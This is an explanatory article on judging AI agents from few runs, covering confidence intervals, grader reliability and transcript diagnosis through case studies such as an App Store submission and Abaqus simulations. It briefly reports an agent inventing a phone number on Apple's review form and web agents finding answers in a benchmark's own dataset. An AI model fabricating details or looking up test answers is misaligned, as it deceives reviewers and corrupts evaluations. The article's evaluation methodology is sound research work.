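The method assumes that the jobs the agent hasn't attempted are like the ones it has, so the order has to be random. If the first five jobs came from the same drainage project, the agent could pass the trial by being good at that project. Random order isn't enough if the agent keeps notes from one job to the next, because its success rate may rise during the trial, and a firm that stopped after six early failures could reject it too soon.

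Stopping early also makes the estimate of the success rate imprecise. After five successes in five jobs, the Wilson interval runs from 57% to 100%. The firm can be fairly sure that the agent succeeds more than 30% of the time, but it can't tell whether the agent will fail one job in three or one in fifty.

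## What can individual tasks and transcripts show?

One verified success shows that an agent can do a particular task under particular conditions, whatever its average score. A single failure is much weaker evidence that it can't, because the agent may have lacked information or a working tool, or been unlucky. The transcript, a record of what the agent read, wrote and ran, can help tell these causes apart. But people can read transcripts selectively, and language models that read them also make mistakes.

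### One success and one failure

In *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities*, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave one agent a single task, to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. Claude Opus 4.6 wrote and submitted a breathing-exercise app in about 45 minutes. Apple's decision came ten days later, and the app is now in the store. This one run showed that an agent can handle the forms, certificates and privacy policy of a real release. App store operators can prepare for automated submissions without knowing how often agents succeed.

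The run provides little evidence about reliability. After one success in one attempt, the 95% Clopper–Pearson interval for the success rate on that task runs from 2.5% to 100%. Three successes in three attempts raise the lower limit to 29%, and ten in ten raise it to 69%. Kapoor and colleagues also warn that such evaluations can't rank models, because results can vary more between runs of one agent than between two agents.

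A failure has more possible explanations than a success. One Buildrix task required EnergyPlus, a program that simulates energy use in buildings. The Claude agents searched the machine, found a copy and scored 100 in every run with a structured request. The GPT agents used simplified substitutes. They may have searched less thoroughly, or their sandbox may have hidden the program. Jiang and colleagues write that the affected runs need repeating with a correct setup. Until then, the failures are poor evidence about the GPT models' ability. Repeated failures are more informative, although even 20 in a row are compatible with a success rate of 16%.

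### What makes a success convincing

A claim based on one success needs a very reliable grader. If an agent does a hard task correctly in 5% of its runs and the grader passes 5% of the wrong results, about half of all passes are false. Adding a second, independent check with the same error rate would reduce false passes to fewer than one in 20. A team with only one success to verify can usually do that check.

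The grader's standards also affect what a result shows. Apple approved the app even though its sound switch does nothing and the agent had invented a phone number for the review form. The approval therefore shows that the agent can get an app published, but not that it can make a good one.

For a success to count, the agent must also have solved the task itself rather than found the answer somewhere. Transcripts can show when an agent looked up the answer. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* mentions web agents that opened the benchmark's own dataset online. But transcripts can't show what a model memorised in training.

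Human help can make an agent look more independent than it is. The app project needed five interventions. Four were necessary because of Apple's rules or a crashed program, and the fifth came after the agent lost track of its login details. Kapoor and colleagues describe the interventions, so readers can decide which ones count against the agent.

*MarkovSim* (Lei, Chen and Zhang, 2026) describes a scaffold of the same name that lets Claude Sonnet 4.5 build and run models in Abaqus, a commercial finite-element program. The system attempted six problems three times each, and a run passed if its answer was within 10% of the published one.

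| Problem | Runs passed | Error in each run |
|---|---|---|
| Membrane under pressure (LE1) | 2 of 3 | −5.1%, no result, +2.1% |
| Hemispherical shell (LE3) | 3 of 3 | +0.7%, +0.4%, +0.4% |
| Membrane with a hot spot (T1) | 2 of 3 | −0.8%, −0.8%, −198% |
| Buckling of an L-shaped bracket | 3 of 3 | +4.1%, +4.1%, +3.7% |
| Tapered beam under gravity | 3 of 3 | +7.1%, +7.0%, +7.8% |
| Vibration of a deep beam | 3 of 3 | −0.03%, −0.04%, −0.03% |

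The agent passed 16 of 18 runs and solved every problem at least twice. In the failed T1 run, it reported a stress of about the right size but with the wrong sign, and none of MarkovSim's own checks caught the mistake. An evaluator who ran T1 only once would have had a one-in-three chance of seeing only the failure.

Repeating a task doesn't reveal an error that every run shares. All three answers for the tapered beam were 7% to 8% too high. The cause may be a harmless difference in software or mesh (the division of the object into small elements). Lei and colleagues allow a 10% error because of such differences. Repeating the simulation with a finer mesh would help show whether the mesh is responsible.

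The agent also had help from a stronger model, Claude Opus 4.8, which acted as a supervising engineer. It reviewed the work 134 times and made 27 corrections, for example to the direction of a load. The bracket problem needed three or four corrections in every run, so those successes were the joint work of both models. The tapered beam needed none, which makes it better evidence of what Claude Sonnet 4.5 can do in this scaffold.

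Three of the problems, including LE1, have had published answers for decades. The errors of −5.1% and +2.1% on LE1 suggest that the agent calculated its answers, since copied answers would have matched exactly. A less obvious risk is that the reviewer knew the published answers and steered the agent towards them. Lei and colleagues used a model as the reviewer partly because a human expert might do this, but the model, Claude Opus 4.8, may have learned the same answers in training.

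This design supports the claim that the agent, with this reviewer, can solve these six problems. MarkovSim's main idea is to clear the agent's working memory at fixed points and rebuild it from files. The design can't show that this improves results, because Lei and colleagues didn't test the same model without it. The text the model had to read at once stayed below 55,000 tokens in all 18 runs, including one with 1,144 model calls. This is fairly good evidence that the mechanism works, because an ordinary program does the clearing and should behave the same way each time.

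### Why simulation software needs only a few test problems

LE1, LE3 and T1 come from a set of problems that engineers use to check finite-element software. NAFEMS, originally the UK's National Agency for Finite Element Methods and Standards, first issued the set in 1986 as an independent alternative to the examples that software companies chose to publicise. The later edition lists 27 problems. Most have a single target number, such as the stress at one point. The targets come from exact mathematical solutions where possible, and otherwise from numerical results by more than one program.

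Such a small set of problems can be useful because each one tests particular parts of the program against a known answer. The set isn't a sample for estimating an average. The Abaqus manual's page on *LE1* gives results for the membrane problem with at least eight types of element, each on a coarse and a fine mesh. If the answer is wrong for only one type, the developers know which part of the program to check.

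The software is also deterministic, apart from tiny rounding differences, so a program that passes once will pass again on the same input. Theory connects the test to other problems. In a linear analysis, for example, doubling the load doubles the stress, so nobody has to test both loads. Theory also predicts that the error should shrink as the mesh gets finer. *FEM-Bench* (Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues, 2026) lists further checks of this kind, such as whether the forces balance.

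Passing a few tests doesn't certify the whole program. The NAFEMS set has no nonlinear problems, so it can't show that a program handles permanent bending of steel correctly. The tests also contained mistakes. Two revisions corrected seven of them, and one test had the wrong target stress at the wrong location.

Known answers are just as useful for grading agents, but the rest of the reasoning mostly doesn't apply to them. An agent can solve a problem in one run and fail in the next, as happened on LE1. On FEM-Bench, a set of 33 tasks in writing finite-element code, Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 tasks at least once in five attempts but only 26 in all five. No theory implies that an agent that sets up a membrane correctly will also set up a bridge correctly, or even the same membrane when the brief is worded differently.

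The standard tests also leave out most of the agent's job. LE1 specifies the shape, material, load and supports because its purpose is to test the software. On a real project, an agent doing the engineer's job has to decide how to represent the structure, and it can get this wrong even when the software works correctly. All 27 corrections in the MarkovSim runs concerned the engineering intent of the model, not how to operate Abaqus.

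A small set of standard problems can work as a screening test. If an agent's tools work but it repeatedly fails simple problems with known answers, it isn't ready for harder ones. Passing them is a reason to test it further.

### Finding out why runs fail

Buildrix shows that diagnosing failures can reveal what a score leaves out. The causes of the agents' 120 failures on the engineers' original requests suggest a problem other than lack of ability. The table gives the main cause the LLM grader named for each failed run.

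| Main cause | Original request | Structured request |
|---|---|---|
| Unclear requirements | 101 | 0 |
| Tools or environment | 15 | 11 |
| Execution mistake | 0 | 9 |
| Weak method | 3 | 6 |
| Unfinished run | 1 | 4 |
| All failures | 120 of 126 runs | 30 of 143 runs |

In many of the 101 cases, the agent had done reasonable work but delivered it in a form the grader couldn't check, such as one combined file instead of seven daily ones. With the structured requests, the success rate rose from 5% to 76%. It would have risen to 85% if clear requirements had turned all 101 failures into successes and changed nothing else, so this explanation of the failures seems broadly right.

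The table also shows a weakness of naming only one cause. Agents surely made some execution mistakes on the original requests too, about eight if the rate was the same as with structured requests. The unclear requirements probably hid these mistakes, which may partly explain why the success rate stopped at 76%.

Transcripts can also explain successes. In the 11 heat-pump runs that beat the engineer's score, they showed that the agents had found the cold-weather operating mode that the engineer had missed. An engineer can check this finding against the data, and a lucky guess is unlikely to occur in all 11 runs. The finding doesn't show that agents usually model equipment better than engineers do.

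Sometimes the grader's own records are enough for a diagnosis. On PLE's agent-built tasks, only 41.3% of Claude Opus 5.5's deliverable items met every hard constraint, although the average item met 91% of its constraints. If a design had nine hard constraints and the agent met each one 91% of the time, independently of the others, it would meet all nine only 43% of the time. The low pass rate therefore doesn't have to mean that the agent is especially bad at safety rules. Han and colleagues don't report which constraints fail most often, but that count would help to distinguish scattered slips, which a final check might catch, from a rule that the agent doesn't understand.

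The best way to test a suspected cause of a failure is to change it and run the task again. FEM-Bench makes this possible for some tasks by offering versions with different amounts of ready-made code. If a model fails to calculate a buckling load from scratch but succeeds when given code for the individual calculations, it can probably combine the steps but not write all of them.

Shi and Zhang applied the same approach to simulation agents. They ran Claude Opus 4.6 in Claude Code once on each of 110 fluid-dynamics cases from FoamBench in three setups. It solved 89 cases without access to tutorials, 102 when it could choose to open them and 106 when it had to read the relevant one. Because it failed only four cases with required reading, at most four cases could have been solved without tutorials but not with required reading. In that event, 21 cases would have been solved only with required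 reading, and an exact test on the 21 to 4 split still gives a p-value of 0.0009. But the 110 cases are variations on 11 basic flows, so the 17 extra successes could come from just two or three flows.

Shi and Zhang's other comparisons support weaker conclusions. When they told the agent to reflect on its work before running the simulation, the score stayed at 106, and they concluded that reflection adds nothing. But only four failures were left to fix, so the test could hardly have shown a benefit. Even if reflection had fixed all four, the p-value would have been 0.125.

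They also found that the agent solved 79 cases with at most two uses of the simulation tools and 106 with up to ten, and they credit the difference to repairs. But some cases need extra tool uses just to prepare the simulation, so part of the gain isn't from repairs. The transcripts could be used to work out how much is. The general-purpose agent also solved more cases than a specialised system, 106 to 97, but this lead is hard to interpret because the specialised system's score comes from an earlier paper and probably an older model.

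Shi and Zhang sensibly treat their smaller test sets, which have 8 to 15 cases, as descriptive. On the set with eight cases, the best agent solved all eight and the worst solved four, and even that difference has a p-value of 0.125.

### Where reading transcripts goes wrong

Evaluators often start with failures, which makes some faults easier to find than others. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* describes a study of 13 models on the 50 tasks of tau-bench Airline. To develop their criteria, the researchers looked for tasks that almost no agent solved, especially ones on which stronger models did relatively worse. Language models then judged whether the grading was right, and the researchers checked the results by hand. They found errors or ambiguities in 25 tasks. Removing those tasks raised the average chance of succeeding in all five of five attempts from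 20.8% to 40.0%.

That rise isn't independent evidence that the tasks were faulty. The two averages imply that the agents scored only 1.6% on the removed tasks, and removing 25 equally difficult but sound tasks would have raised the average just as much. The evidence for the diagnosis comes from the manual checks and another team's earlier discovery of many of the same problems. A search that starts from failures is also likely to miss tasks that are too easy to pass, such as those on this benchmark that an agent can pass by doing nothing.

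Automated readers introduce other errors. Kapoor and Stroebl used one on their leaderboard's transcripts and discovered a serious bug in a scaffold. They then checked a sample of the flagged transcripts by hand. This kind of check shows how many flags are false, but to find out how many problems the reader missed, someone must also check a sample of unflagged transcripts. Having several models label the same transcript doesn't replace these checks, because the models can all make the same mistake.

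Evaluators who choose categories after reading the transcripts can mistake chance patterns for meaningful ones. If two agents are equally good and an evaluator compares them on 20 independent kinds of mistake, the chance of at least one significant difference at the 5% level is about 64%. Pilditch, Voudouris and colleagues (2026) point out in *Transect* that evaluators also choose the model that reads the transcripts, its instructions and the unit it labels, which could be a single action or a whole phase of work. Even if each choice is reasonable, another team could choose differently and reach a different conclusion.

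Their software, Transect, uses categories defined before the analysis and links every label to the passage it came from. Users can rename a category without changing its definition to see whether the labels change. Pilditch and colleagues tried it on one machine-learning research project in which Claude Opus 4.7 and its 79 helper agents produced 13 million tokens. They found much operational work and manuscript writing but little sustained work on hypotheses. The project's brief had already supplied the research question, so the same model might behave differently with a more open one. They note that better organised transcripts don't make up for having too few runs.

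A benchmark with 20 tasks and three runs per task produces 60 transcripts. A team could develop its categories on the 15 transcripts from five of the tasks, then apply them unchanged to the other 45. A language model could find the relevant passages, and two engineers could label them without knowing which agent produced them or how it scored. If the most common diagnosis were a missing tool or an unclear instruction, the team could fix it and rerun the affected tasks.
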